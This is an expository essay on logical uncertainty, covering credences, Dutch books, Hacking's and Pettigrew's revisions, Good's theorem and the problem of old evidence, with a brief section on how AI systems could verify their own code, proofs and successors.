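# Degrees of belief in unproved mathematical claims, and AI systems that check their own code, proofs and successors

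## Degrees of belief and why probability theory demands certainty about theorems

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The definition of π determines every digit, but nobody knows whether the googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) is odd or even, and no observation of the world would settle it. Probability theory, the standard mathematical theory of rational belief, doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because anyone who obeys its rules must be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* (2016) that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. Philosophers later encountered it when considering bets on uncomputed digits of π and when asking how a fact that scientists already know can support a new theory. It is now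 also a practical problem in computer science, because AI systems write programs and proofs, and whether these are correct depends on what follows from text we already have.

### Credences, prices and coherence

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The classical interpretation treats this number as a price. For example, a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0, or 80 cents, to someone with credence 0.8 in rain. That person will buy the bet for up to 80 cents and sell it for 80 cents or more. The price at which a person is indifferent between buying and selling therefore reveals their credence. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this method to weighing an object on a balance.

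Schwarz also explains why a degree of belief cannot be defined as the price a person would pay for a bet. A second million is worth less to most people than the first, so they do not value bets strictly by the expected money. Some bets also affect whether the claim being bet on is true. For example, a person who is confident that they will place no bets today should not pay 90 cents for a bet that they will place none, since buying it makes the claim false. The price is still a usable measure of belief when the stakes are small and the bet does not affect the claim.

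Three axioms govern credences. No credence is below 0. A logical truth has credence 1. And if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the two separate credences. Suppose a commuter is thinking about snow and a late train, and spreads credence over the four possibilities like this:

| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.15 | 0.05 |
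| No snow | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The four numbers sum to 1. The credence in snow is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and the credence in a late train is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Credences that satisfy the axioms are *coherent*.

The usual argument for coherence uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, a total of 1.05. This person will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the person spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 either way. A set of bets that are each acceptable to a person but together guarantee that person a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Any violation of the probability axioms makes a Dutch book possible. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that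 no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

The axioms constrain credences at one moment. *Conditionalization* is the rule for changing them when one learns something new. After learning E, the new credence in H equals the old credence in H given E, which is the old credence in "H and E" divided by the old credence in E. If the commuter looks out and sees snow, the credences in the two possibilities without snow drop to 0. The other two credences, 0.15 and 0.05, scale up to sum to 1 while keeping their ratio of three to one. The credence in a late train rises from 0.25 to 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

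### From the axioms to certainty

Let p stand for "it snows" and q for "the train is late". The arrow means "if … then", which is false only when the left side is true and the right side false. Few people see at a glance whether the sentence ((p → q) → p) → p is always true, but it takes only a minute to check. If it snows, the last p is true, and so is the whole sentence. If it does not snow, p → q is true, which makes (p → q) → p false, and an "if … then" sentence with a false left side is true. The sentence therefore holds in all four cells of the table, so its credence is 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.70 = 1. This credence does not depend on the commuter's opinions about weather and trains, or on whether the commuter has checked the sentence. Any logical truth, however long, holds in every cell of any such table and so gets credence 1.

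Anyone who assigns a theorem a probability below 1 is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who has not worked out that the theorem is true and gives it a probability of 0.9 will sell, for 90 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it is true. Since the theorem is true in every possible case, the seller always pays the dollar and loses 10 cents.

Adding credences in the same way shows that a coherent thinker is never less confident of a consequence than of the claim that entails it. Let e be "it snows and the train is late" and h be "the train is late". Since e entails h, h is true in every cell where e is true, and may be true in others. So the credence in h is the credence in e plus the credence in "h and not e", here 0.15 + 0.10, and it cannot be smaller than the credence in e. This holds even if nobody has noticed the entailment. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism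 for non-ideal agents*, trace the trouble to this result together with the earlier one, that a coherent thinker is certain of all logical truths.

Facts about the digits of π depend on the axioms of arithmetic as well as on logic, but the entailment rule still applies to them. A proof of an arithmetical theorem uses only finitely many axioms of arithmetic. Those axioms entail the theorem, so a coherent thinker who is certain of them is certain of the theorem too. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, a coherent thinker must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. This condition, called *logical omniscience*, is certainty of every logical truth and of every consequence of what one believes.

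Assigning a credence of 0.5 to each of the claims "the googolth digit is odd" and "the googolth digit is even" conflicts with the rest of probability theory. One of them is false as a matter of arithmetic, and an impossible claim entails every other claim, because there is no possibility in which it is true and the other is false. By the entailment rule, every claim must then have a credence of at least 0.5. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, applies this to the claim "I will win $1 billion", which makes a bet on the digit seem to be worth $500 million.

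### Why a coherent thinker never learns a theorem

Suppose the commuter now "learns" that ((p → q) → p) → p is true. Conditionalization sets the credence in every possibility that the new information excludes to 0, then scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. Here the information excludes nothing and the credences already sum to 1, so the credence in a late train stays at 0.25 and all the others stay the same too. In general, if T is a theorem and X is any claim, the new credence in X is the credence in "X and T" divided by the credence in T. The first equals the credence in X and the second is 1, so the credence in X doesn't change. Indirect evidence, such as news that a reliable computer has confirmed T or that a famous mathematician believes it, cannot raise the credence in T either, because it is already 1.

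Actual thinkers often change their minds by calculating. To check whether 1,000,003 is prime, a person can divide it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. Every division leaves a remainder, so the number is prime. A person who starts with a middling credence that it is prime and ends up certain has done some *logical learning*, a change of credence that comes from proving or computing something, with no new observation. Logical learning can also change a credence without settling the claim. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A coherent credence in the conjecture could not rise for this reason, because it would already have taken account of everything Zhang proved.

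On the standard theory, a person who doesn't know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds is merely ignorant, but one who doesn't know the smallest prime above a million is irrational. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber thought this difference absurd and held that the two kinds of ignorance should be treated alike. His own concern was how evidence already known can support a theory.

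Defenders of the theory reply that every science idealizes. A physicist starts with a block on a frictionless plane and adds friction later, and an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. This is a good reply when nearly all the uncertainty is about the world. A doctor estimating the chance of an infection, for example, loses very little by treating arithmetic as settled. But when the open question is itself mathematical, the idealization removes the very uncertainty being studied.

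The betting argument is also at its weakest for logical truths. To exploit the person who sells at 90 cents, a bookmaker has to know that the sentence is a logical truth. If neither of them knows, the seller is still mathematically certain to lose, but nobody can foresee the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that if a "sure" loss has to be one that somebody could work out by a fixed procedure, the argument no longer supports certainty about all logical truths, because no procedure identifies them all. The article also considers a person who has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth or a logical falsehood. A credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable for that person than a credence of 1, even though 0.5 is open to a sure loss and 1, if it happens to be right, is not. Ian Hacking revised the probability axioms in 1967 because of considerations like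 these.

### Logical and empirical uncertainty

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker knows exactly which program it runs but may still be unsure of the output. If the input depends on a coin toss out of sight, the uncertainty is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program instead takes no input and computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the uncertainty is logical, and the onlooker can remove it with pencil and paper, without observing anything new. Real cases usually mix the two.

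There is no agreement on what a person lacks when they fail to see that a theorem is true. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), describes a chess player who walks into a checkmate two moves deep. The player knew the position and how every piece moves, so they would learn nothing new from an explanation of the mate. On this view, the player has the information but fails to retrieve it in the form the move requires. Schwarz finds it unhelpful to say that the player gave some credence to an impossible position in which the move was safe. That diagnosis seems right, but Schwarz has no worked-out model to replace such credences and is not sure that a simple one exists. A person who must decide today whether to trust an unproved claim still needs some way to weigh it.

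People can be uncertain about a mathematical claim for three different reasons. One is that they know a method for settling it but lack the computing resources to carry it out. Known formulas determine the digits of π, for example, but calculating the googolth digit is far beyond any computer. Exhaustively testing ordinary software can be impractical for the same reason. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

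For other questions, nobody has found a method. Mathematicians do not know, for example, whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. They know of no calculation that would settle the question if they had a more powerful computer. They need an idea, and they cannot say how much work it would take to find.

Finally, for some classes of question, no method can answer every case correctly. The classic example is whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Suppose some program H always answered this correctly. One could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and in 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended it to every property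 of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. People can still prove that many individual programs stop, but no single procedure is right about every program, however much computing time it has.

### Proofs, specifications and three questions for an AI system

A *formal system* is a precise language together with axioms and rules of proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, builds each number from 0 using a "next number" operation s, so 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. For example, we can prove 1 + 1 = 2 by rewriting s(0) + s(0) as s(s(0) + 0), using the second axiom, and then as s(s(0)), using the first. A proof can be checked mechanically, line by line, even if finding it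 took centuries.

A formal system is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, which is a weaker property because a system could prove a false statement about numbers without ever proving its negation. A proof therefore justifies as much confidence in its conclusion as the reader has in the system's soundness.

A *proof checker* is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. The best known is Lean. The section *Validating a Lean Proof* in its manual, the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement the user had in mind. For software, the statement comes from a *specification*, a precise account of what the program is meant to do. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output list be in ascending order, a program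 that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Even then, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out, a proof about a program covers the program as written, and anyone who runs the compiled version is trusting the compiler as well.

These definitions matter for AI systems because these systems increasingly write their own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that as of May 2026 the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The company thinks this trend, if it continues far enough, would lead to a system that designs and builds its own successor, but says this has not happened yet. Such a system may face three questions about itself.

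Whether a program meets its specification follows from the code and the specification, so a system that has run a thousand successful tests but has no proof faces logical uncertainty. The system may also be unsure whether a proof is correct. If a checker accepts a formal proof, the remaining questions are whether the logic is sound, whether the checker is reliable, and whether the statement is worded correctly. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose leaves much more room for doubt.

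Whether a successor will keep a given property is the hardest of the three questions. The answer depends on everything the successor will ever do, in surroundings that nobody can list in advance, so it involves empirical as well as logical uncertainty. A system that tries to settle the logical part by proof also runs into Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable. In practice, the decision is often made by a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) extends the word "sound" to gates, calling a gate sound if it never accepts a change that is not an improvement. The gate has to stop and give an answer, but the quality of the change may depend on behaviour that continues without limit.

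## Betting on a remote digit of π

Someone who has to act today cannot first prove every theorem that bears on the choice. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) had derived personal probabilities from a person's preferences, illustrated this difficulty with a bet. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π has to compute the digit, which Savage thought wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would end in paradox, but he could not show it. Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012), a reprint of a paper from 1967, opens with this passage from Savage.

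Suppose that naming the digit correctly wins $1 and computing it costs $50. Someone with credence 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits expects to win 10 cents by guessing. Computing the digit first raises the expected winnings to $1, but that spends $50 to gain 90 cents, so it is more sensible to guess. The standard theory cannot express this reasoning, because in it a coherent thinker is already certain of the digit and gains nothing by computing it.

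In a 1974 preface, Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the betting approach, accepted that a person may be uncertain about something knowable by computation or deduction because they are unwilling or unable to make the effort. But the axioms he defended with bets do not allow this uncertainty. The statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles quotes the preface in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*.

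### Hacking's personal possibility

Hacking kept the betting argument but changed which outcomes it considers. A real bet pays only when people find out whether the claim is true, so a bet on a digit that nobody ever computes never pays. A person checking whether a set of bets guarantees a loss should therefore consider the discoveries that, as far as they know, might be made. Hacking calls a claim *possible* for a person if the person does not know it to be false.

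This notion depends on what people have worked out. Someone can know p, and know that if p then q, yet not know q because they have not drawn the inference. For that person "not q" remains possible, even though it is logically inconsistent with what they know.

Credences must then attach to sentences. Many philosophers identify the content of a sentence with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. On that view, "1 + 1 = 2" and "1,000,003 is prime" have the same content, since both are true in every world, so nobody could be surer of one than the other. But most people are surer of the first, and a theory that assigns credences to sentences can represent that difference.

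Hacking kept the axiom that no credence is below 0. He also kept the arithmetic of the other two axioms but made each apply only when the person knows the relevant logical fact. If a person knows that a sentence is true, their credence in it is 1. If they know that two sentences cannot both be true, their credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences in each. A bettor who knows that a digit of π is exactly one of 0 to 9 therefore needs ten credences that sum to 1, and 0.1 for each is acceptable.

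Hacking also ranked theories of credence by their notion of possibility. The more a theory counts as possible, the less it demands of a thinker, as these four notions illustrate:

| What counts as possible | What the theory demands |
|---|---|
| Only what is actually true | Certainty of every truth, including tomorrow's weather |
| Whatever logic and arithmetic allow | Certainty of every theorem and every digit of π |
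| Whatever the person could not refute by a short deduction | Certainty of easy theorems |
| Whatever the person does not know to be false | Certainty of what the person already knows |

### When calculation pays

With these credences a person can put a price on a calculation. In Hacking's example, which compares two products of binary numbers, guessing is worth 80 cents and calculating is worth $2.40 before subtracting the cost of calculating. These figures fit a person who has a credence of 0.6 that 1011 × 1101 is larger than 1110 × 1010, and who may accept or refuse a bet that wins $4 if the claim is true and loses $4 if it is false. Accepting at a glance is worth 0.6 × $4 − 0.4 × $4, or 80 cents. A person who calculates first will accept only if the claim is true, which is worth 0.6 × $4, or $2.40. The extra $1.60 is the expected loss that the calculation avoids.

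If each step of calculation costs 25 cents, calculating the digit is better than guessing it when the calculation takes six steps or fewer. Six steps cost $1.50 and leave 90 cents, slightly more than the guess is worth, while seven cost $1.75 and leave 65 cents.

Binary multiplication consists of shifting and adding. The first product is 1011 + 101100 + 1011000 = 10001111, which takes two additions. The second is 11100 + 1110000 = 10001100, which takes one. The final comparison is a fourth step. The four steps cost the person $1, and the calculation is worth $1.40 after costs. In decimal, the first product is 143 and the second is 140, so the person accepts the bet and wins.

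I. J. Good proved the general result behind this example in a three-page note, also in 1967. The result is that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, where utility measures how much a person values an outcome. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, and the binary bet is enough to show how it works. Each entry below is the credence in an outcome multiplied by that outcome's payoff.

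| | First product larger | First product not larger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | +$2.40 | −$1.60 | +$0.80 |
| Refuse the bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without the calculation, the person has to pick a single row, and the better row totals 80 cents. With it, the person can pick the better entry in each column, which gives $2.40 + $0. Picking the best entry in every column can never total less than keeping to one row, because in each column the best entry is at least as large as the entry in that row. Writing f(j, k) for the entry for act j and result k, the inequality is:

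Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

In Good's general version, an experiment may give only partial information about the hypotheses that matter. The entry f(j, k) is then a sum over all hypotheses H. Each term is the credence in H, times the probability of result k if H is true, times the utility of act j if H is true. The same inequality completes the proof. The two sides are equal when one act is best whatever the result, because the information then cannot change the decision.

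Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence should be a better guide than one based on less. One could object that the theorem recommends gathering new evidence, while Ayer had asked about evidence already in hand. Good replied that consulting one's own records is also an observation, worth making if it takes almost no effort. A calculation is similar because it reveals something that the person's existing information already settles.

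Several people had discovered the theorem earlier. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's 1954 book. Savage had proved in that book that free information is worth having, thirteen years before he described the bet on π. The result could not help him with that bet, because in his theory the bettor has no arithmetic left to learn.

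Good did allow for such gains. He held that probabilities can change through thinking alone, and he called them evolving and later *dynamic* probabilities. His example was computer chess. The rules and the position on the board determine the result under perfect play, so a logically omniscient player would know it. A program that searches only a few moves ahead can only estimate its chances, and the estimate changes as it searches further, even though the position stays the same. Good wanted a rational thinker to include the time and effort of thinking when maximizing expected utility, and so to stop searching when the expected benefit no longer justifies another minute.

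The theorem has conditions, however. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion clearly false as usually stated and looks for the fault in the proof's assumptions. One is that finding out the answer affects the payoff only through the choice that follows. A quiz that disqualifies anyone who uses pencil and paper breaks this condition, so a contestant can lose the prize by doing a free calculation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, also think the theorem may be false. They advise instead making one's act depend on the answer to a question, and they hold that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this. The binary bet passes their test because the calculation makes acceptance depend on which product is larger.

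Another difficulty is that some people have no exact credence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails on the plausible existing decision theories for such people. This matters in mathematics because, although 0.1 is a natural credence for each of the ten digits, someone asked about an unproved conjecture may be able to say only that their credence lies between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Weakness, sure losses and laziness

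Hacking's axioms require very little of a person who knows no logic. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B", but has not yet examined how the sentences are built. All eight combinations of true and false are possible for this person, so any three credences are acceptable, including 0.8 in A and 0.3 in C. Skipper and Bjerring object that some ways of avoiding logical omniscience only replace it with another idealization, while others abandon logical competence entirely. Hacking's theory seems open to the second objection.

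The theory permits fewer credences as the person learns how the claims are related. Once the person sees that C is "A or B", only four of the eight combinations remain possible. The credence in C must then be at least as high as the credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two, so 0.8 and 0.3 are no longer acceptable together. If the person also learns that A and B cannot both be true, the credence in C must equal that sum.

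The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci suspected in 2018 that a requirement of this kind is empty, because for any sentence there could be somebody who has not ruled out its falsity. But the requirement can bind one person without binding everybody. A logic teacher who has checked "if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p" many times has ruled out its falsity and must be certain of it. A teacher whose confidence slips to 0.5 in a moment of confusion breaks the rule. This answers Dogramaci well, but Skipper and Bjerring only partly. Hacking's axioms cover the logical facts a person has noticed, but don't specify which ones a competent person ought to notice next. Theories of fragmented belief are attempts to fill that gap.

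The revised theory also allows some Dutch books, such as the one against a person who sells a $1 bet on a theorem for 90 cents. Hacking answers that the seller cannot recognise this loss in advance. As far as the seller knows, the sentence might turn out to be false, and the seller would then keep the 90 cents. Anyone who has seen the result of a race can also take money from people who have not, and nobody concludes that the losers were irrational.

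The comparison with the race is imperfect, because a bookmaker who has seen a proof of the theorem may know nothing about the world that the seller does not. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who took up Hacking's approach in 2020, has a better argument. A Dutch book counts against a person because refusing all the bets would have been better in every possibility, so the critic has to say which possibilities count. If only the actual one counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which is absurd. It is also too strict to count every way things could really have been. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so in all those possibilities whatever is true of one is true of the other. But someone who has never heard that Carmichael changed his name can accept bets that treat them as two men, and be certain to lose, without being irrational. Pettigrew sees no reason to judge a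 person more harshly than this for failing to rule out a possibility that only a long deduction excludes.

I think this settles the question of blame, but it doesn't protect the seller from an opponent who calculates faster. Anyone who regularly trades with such opponents has reason to want that protection. The logical inductor, an algorithm that prices unproved statements, addresses this problem for opponents with limited computing power.

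One objection is that the theory excuses laziness. If ignorance of a theorem justifies a middling credence in it, a person could follow the rules without ever thinking. Hacking answered this with Good's theorem. A person who expects a calculation to improve a decision by more than it costs ought to do it, and others can fairly criticise them for skipping it. In the binary bet, someone who could calculate the answer in four steps at 25 cents each but guesses instead gives up 60 cents of expected value.

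This reply assumes that the person can estimate in advance how much effort the thinking will take and how it will help. That is easy for a multiplication but often impossible for an open problem, since nobody knows how long a proof will take to find or whether one exists. Estimating the value of a calculation also takes effort, so one could ask whether that estimate is worth making, and so on without end. In practice people make a rough estimate and stop. Neither Hacking's axioms nor Good's theorem determines when to stop, so Savage had some reason to suspect a paradox.

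### Pettigrew's account of logical learning

Hacking's axioms constrain credences at one moment. Pettigrew asked how credences should change when a person learns some logic, and distinguished two cases. In the first, the person already has a credence in the sentence they learn to be true, as when a student has credence 0.7 in a formula before a tutor confirms it. Conditionalization then works exactly as it does for news about the weather. Garber had treated the discovery that a theory entails a known fact in this way, by giving the entailment claim its own credence.

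In other cases, the discovery rules out possibilities, but the person had no credence in any sentence describing the discovery. The person who notices that C is "A or B" may never have considered the sentence "C is the disjunction of A and B". Pettigrew's rule for these cases is *superconditioning*. The person finds a set of weights on the individual possibilities that sum to 1 and reproduce their present credences, removes the possibilities that the discovery rules out, and scales up the remaining weights to sum to 1.

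Suppose a person knows that C is "A or B" and has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The only weights that give these credences are the following:

| Possibility | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 |
| Only A true | 1/12 |
| Only B true | 6/12 |
| Neither true | 3/12 |

The person then works through a truth table, a list of every combination of truth values, and finds that A and B cannot both be true. This eliminates the top row, and the other three weights sum to 10/12. Dividing each by 10/12 gives new credences of 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C. If the table had shown that A and B are both true, all three credences would have become 1.

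Pettigrew gives two arguments for the rule. The first is that a person who plans to update in any other way is vulnerable to a set of bets, some placed before the discovery and some after, that together lose money in every possibility the person has not ruled out. The second is that, under a broad class of measures of how far credences lie from the truth, some other combination of starting credences and plan is more accurate than the person's own in every one of those possibilities.

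The rule often allows more than one answer about what to believe after a logical discovery. For example, the person who does not know how A, B and C are related might have a credence of 0.5 in each. Equal weights on the eight possibilities reproduce these credences, but so does a weight of 0.5 on "all true" and 0.5 on "all false". If the person then notices that C is "A or B", the credence in C rises to 0.75 with the equal weights and stays at 0.5 with the other weights. The rule allows both results, and the starting credences contain no information that favours one over the other.

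The account does give a definite test for when logical ignorance is irrational. A person ought to work something out if the expected gain outweighs the effort. Where several sets of weights fit the person's credences, the obligation holds only if the gain outweighs the effort on all of them. Almost anyone can see in a few seconds that "not (A or B)" implies "not A", so doubting it is hardly ever excusable. A first-year student may reasonably be unsure of a law that would take an hour to derive, but it would be unreasonable for a teacher who has derived it a hundred times to be unsure of it. The gain can also be an improvement in accuracy, so people may have reason to work something out even when no bet depends on it. They would have to judge for themselves how much effort a given improvement in accuracy is worth, because the theory does not specify this.

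Pettigrew also uses the test to explain what is right about the standard theory. Deduction would take no time or effort for a thinker with unlimited speed and memory, so such a thinker ought to know every logical truth. It need not know every fact about the weather, because observing the world would still take time and effort.

### Degrees of incoherence

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who work on the foundations of statistics, kept the axioms of probability unchanged. They treat a person who is unsure of a digit of π as incoherent, and they measure how incoherent by the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, relative to the size of the bets. They consider several ways of scaling the loss, and a simple one is to divide it by the total stake. On that scale, a person with credence 0.9 in a theorem will lose 10 cents on a $1 bet, for a score of 0.1. A person with credence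 0.1 in each possible digit will sell a $1 bet on the correct digit for 10 cents and lose 90 cents, for a score of 0.9. If a calculation raises the credence in the correct digit to 0.99 and lowers the others to match, the score falls to 0.01.

The proposal keeps a single standard for everybody and gives thinking a clear purpose, which is to lower the score. But people cannot work out their own score without computing the digit. The score can also reward luck. Someone who picks a digit at random, becomes certain of it and happens to be right scores 0, while a careful person who gives each digit 0.1 scores 0.9. For a bettor who cannot carry out the computation, 0.1 is still the better credence, and Hacking's theory can justify it.

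## Mercury's orbit and evidence already known

Requiring certainty about logic also causes trouble in the natural sciences, because scientists often defend a new theory with facts they have known for years. The standard example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, its closest point to the sun, shifts a little with each orbit. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier recognised that the shift is slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Astronomers put the unexplained part at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

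In 1915 Albert Einstein calculated this extra motion from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, and got 43 arcseconds. He had not used Mercury's orbit to construct the theory, and he wrote that the result gave him heart palpitations. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, reports that nearly all physicists, then and now, have regarded the Mercury result as the most powerful of the theory's three early tests, ahead of the bending of light by the sun and the reddening of light by gravity.

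### Glymour's problem

Write P(H) for a person's credence in a hypothesis H, and P(H | E) for their credence in H given E. Many philosophers say that E *confirms* H for that person if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a fact the person already knows can never meet this condition. Someone who knows E has P(E) = 1, so conditionalizing on E changes nothing, just as with a theorem:

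P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

By this definition, Mercury's orbit gave Einstein no support for general relativity. Copernicus also could not have supported his theory with centuries of earlier observations, and Newton could not have supported his with laws that Kepler had already established.

One reply is that nobody is completely certain of an astronomical measurement. van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, thought that this reply, if true, would remove the problem altogether. But the anomaly would still confirm general relativity very little. If H entails E, then P(H | E) is P(H) / P(E), so with a credence of 0.99 in the anomaly, a credence of 0.3 in general relativity would rise only to 0.303. David Christensen proposed measuring support by P(H | E) − P(H | not E) instead. This difference can be large when P(E) is just below 1, but Sprenger (2015), in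 *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, points out that it may have no definite value when P(E) is exactly 1, because calculating P(H | not E) then means dividing by zero.

Garber separated two questions that Glymour's argument raises. The historical question is how thinking about Mercury raised Einstein's confidence in general relativity in 1915. The ahistorical question is why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for the theory when a physicist learned about it years ago and hearing it again no longer raises their confidence.

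### Garber's model of learning an entailment

Garber accepted Glymour's conclusion for some cases. If a scientist designs a theory to produce a known fact, and knows from the start that it does, the fact cannot later make the scientist more confident in the theory, because the scientist's initial credence already reflects it. But a scientist who discovers only later that a theory entails a known fact can become more confident in the theory. A logically omniscient thinker could never make such a discovery, so Garber attributed the historical problem to the assumption of logical omniscience.

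Garber first considered I. J. Good's model of evolving probabilities, in which a person who learns that H entails E sets P(E | H) to 1 and then adjusts their other credences to restore coherence. Garber raised three objections to it.

Garber's first objection was that the model does not determine what the person should believe. Suppose P(H) is 0.3 and P(H and E) is 0.2. Once the person learns that H entails E, these two numbers must be equal. The person can lower the first to 0.2, raise the second to 0.3, or raise both to 0.4, so confidence in H may fall, stay the same or rise. Garber also disliked having one rule, conditionalization, for learning facts about the world and another for learning logic. His most serious objection was that the model requires no change in the case of Mercury, because a person who is certain of E already has P(E | H) = 1 before learning the entailment.

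Garber proposed conditionalizing on logical discoveries too. In Einstein's case, H is general relativity, E is the known evidence about Mercury's orbit, and X is the sentence "H entails E". When Einstein finishes the calculation and learns X, his new credence in H should be P(H | X). This can differ from P(H) only if his earlier credence in X was below 1, which the standard theory seems to forbid for a true entailment. Hacking had weakened the probability axioms to allow such credences, but Garber thought this gave up too much of their mathematical structure.

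Garber changed the language instead. Some philosophers imagine a scientific robot with credences in every sentence of one ideal language for all of science. Garber compared his approach to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the current problem. The calculator treats each sentence as *atomic*, meaning that it has no internal structure. For Mercury, the sentences are H, E and X, which can be true or false in eight combinations. Coherence requires certainty only about sentences that are true in all eight, such as "X or not X". X is true in four and false in four, so it can have any credence.

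An atomic sentence could mean anything, so Garber added a condition, (K*), to make X behave like an entailment:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

This gives zero credence to the case where A is true and entails B but B is false. So a person who is certain that A entails B and that B is false must be certain that A is false.

Garber then proved that (K*) does not reintroduce logical omniscience. Even in a language with infinitely many atomic sentences, coherent credences can satisfy (K*) and lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence of the form "A entails B", except those in which A is a tautology (true in every combination) and B is a contradiction. Those sentences must have credence 0.

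This theorem does not cover Mercury, because the credences in its proof make nobody certain of an ordinary fact such as a planet's orbit. Garber proved another theorem for known evidence. Choose any credence s for H and any credence r for X, both strictly between 0 and 1. Except in a few special cases, such as when E is a contradiction, there are infinitely many coherent ways to satisfy (K*) with P(E) = 1 and P(H | X) greater than P(H). The proof divides the credence like this:

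| | X true | X false |
|---|---|---|
| H true | rs + ε | s(1 − r) − ε |
| H false | r(1 − s) − ε | (1 − r)(1 − s) + ε |

If ε were 0, H and X would be independent, and learning X would not change the credence in H. A positive ε moves credence to the cells where H and X are both true or both false. ε can be any positive number up to the smaller of s(1 − r) and r(1 − s).

Suppose, for example, that a physicist in 1915 is certain of Mercury's motion and has a credence of 0.3 in general relativity. The physicist's credence that the theory entails the motion is 0.8 if the theory is true and 0.2 if it is false. The credences are then:

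| | X true | X false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| H false | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

If the calculation shows that the theory entails the motion, the credence in general relativity rises from 0.30 to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If it shows that the theory does not entail it, the credence falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10. The credence in Mercury's motion stays at 1 throughout. Garber's model shows how a calculation could have raised Einstein's confidence without a new observation.

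### Whether the new sentence means "entails"

(K*) still holds when "A and B" replaces "A entails B", so it does not ensure that X is about entailment. Van Fraassen wanted a further condition, based on how people prove entailments by assuming A and deriving B. In his version, "A entails B" has credence 1 if the credences in "A and B" and in A would stay equal after every possible update. But conditionalization never raises a credence from 0, so someone who is certain of E remains certain of it after every update. The condition then gives X a credence of 1 from the start, so that person cannot discover X later. Van Fraassen proved that under this condition "A entails B" always has the same credence as the ordinary "if A then B".

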